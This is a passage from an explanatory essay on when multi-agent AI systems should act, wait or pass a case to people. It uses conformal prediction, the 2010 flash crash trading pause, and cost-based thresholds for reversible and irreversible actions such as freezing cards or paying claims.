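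Stopping early weakens the guarantee further, because the guarantee applies to a round chosen in advance, while under the rule in the table the system acts in the first round that leaves a single answer. With four rounds and a 5% chance of losing the right answer in each, the chance of losing it at least once could be as high as 20%. In engineering, the answers settled before any discussion were right 97% of the time, while the few settled in the final round were right 70% of the time. The developer could use stricter cutoffs to allow for the repeated checks, but that would send more cases to people.

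The method also assumes that new cases resemble the old ones. If fraudsters began using language models to write their claims, a cutoff based on last year's claims might no longer work. Since a plain 95% threshold flagged nearly as many of the panel's unanimous errors, the main advantages of conformal prediction are its guarantee for a fixed round and the short list of options it gives the reviewer.

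### The five-second pause of May 2010

Some exchanges have rules that impose a delay when prices move too fast. The flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour, tested a very short delay. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page lists them. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report at length and adds an analysis of trading records.

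At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its automated program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Heavier trading made the program sell faster, even if other traders were only reacting to the falling price. The futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the amount at the start of the day.

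At that moment, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices then stabilized and rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the exchange, put the reopening price at 1056.75 and the price three minutes later at 1097.

The pause seems to have helped by bringing in buyers. According to CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, traders could enter, change and cancel orders during the five seconds, which supplied the missing demand. The company has an interest in crediting its own safeguard, and we can't tell from one crash whether prices would have recovered without it. But the explanation fits the shortage of buy orders just before the pause.

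The pause's effect was also limited to one market. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Pausing one AI agent may likewise achieve little if others continue to act on the same conclusion.

A delay can improve a decision only if the system uses it to obtain new information, such as a document, a test result or the opinion of a person who hasn't seen the votes. If agents in a debate just pause for five seconds, the same models will read the same messages afterwards, and the odds that they are right should not change.

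The delay should depend on how long people need to respond. An official advisory committee thought the five-second trading pause had worked well but might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Buyers may need only seconds to place an order, but the towing company may need an hour to find its records.

Kirilenko and colleagues recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that traders don't gain by acting first. Agents could similarly submit their verdicts separately during the pause and see the others' only when all are in. Exchanges can also pause related markets together. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes a current safeguard that stops matching orders for a few seconds. When a share-index future triggers it, trading stops in the whole group of related futures and their options.

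### When waiting does harm

The main objection to enforced delay is that it can do more harm than the mistakes it prevents. A trader who urgently needs to sell can't do so during a pause, and a patient with sepsis gets sicker while the doctors wait for another test. In the calculations so far, waiting does the same harm whether or not the claim is true. But it often does most of its harm when the claim is true, because the system then delays a needed action.

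Suppose a bank's agents report that a card has been stolen, and the true odds that it has are 4 to 1. Waiting an hour would settle the question, but if the card is stolen, the thief will take 10 in that hour. The bank should act when the odds are above *W*/*D*, where *W* is the harm from acting wrongly and *D* is the harm from waiting when action was needed, which here is 10.

Freezing a card that isn't stolen costs 2, so the bank should freeze a card when the odds of theft are above 1 to 5, or about 17% confidence. Permanently closing an account by mistake costs 50, so the bank should close one only at odds above 5 to 1, or about 83%. At 4 to 1, the bank should freeze the card and leave the account open. If it had counted seven matching reports as independent, it would have put the odds at 128 to 1 and closed the account.

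Freezing the card also makes it less risky to wait before the permanent step, because the thief can no longer spend anything. A system can often split a decision this way, setting a low threshold for a step that is easy to undo and a high one for the rest.

An action is only reversible in practice if someone notices the mistake in time. Suppose a wrong payment costs the insurer 50 if nobody notices, and 2 if someone notices and the insurer recovers the money. If the insurer notices 90% of such mistakes, they cost 6.8 on average, and if waiting costs 1, it should pay only when it is at least 85% confident. If it notices only half, they cost 26 on average and the threshold rises to 96%. The models that approved the payment are poorly suited to finding these mistakes, since they would probably make the same judgment again.

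A stopping rule also needs a default for when time runs out. Morandi's system returns its best answer with a label, while Wang and colleagues' system passes the case to a person. Returning an answer is reasonable if a mistake is easy to correct. For a large or permanent action, the label is useful only if it stops the action from going ahead automatically.

The insurer could pay for the tow and a rental van as soon as its models agree, since both cost little and the customer needs them now. It could hold the engine payment until the towing company confirms the job.
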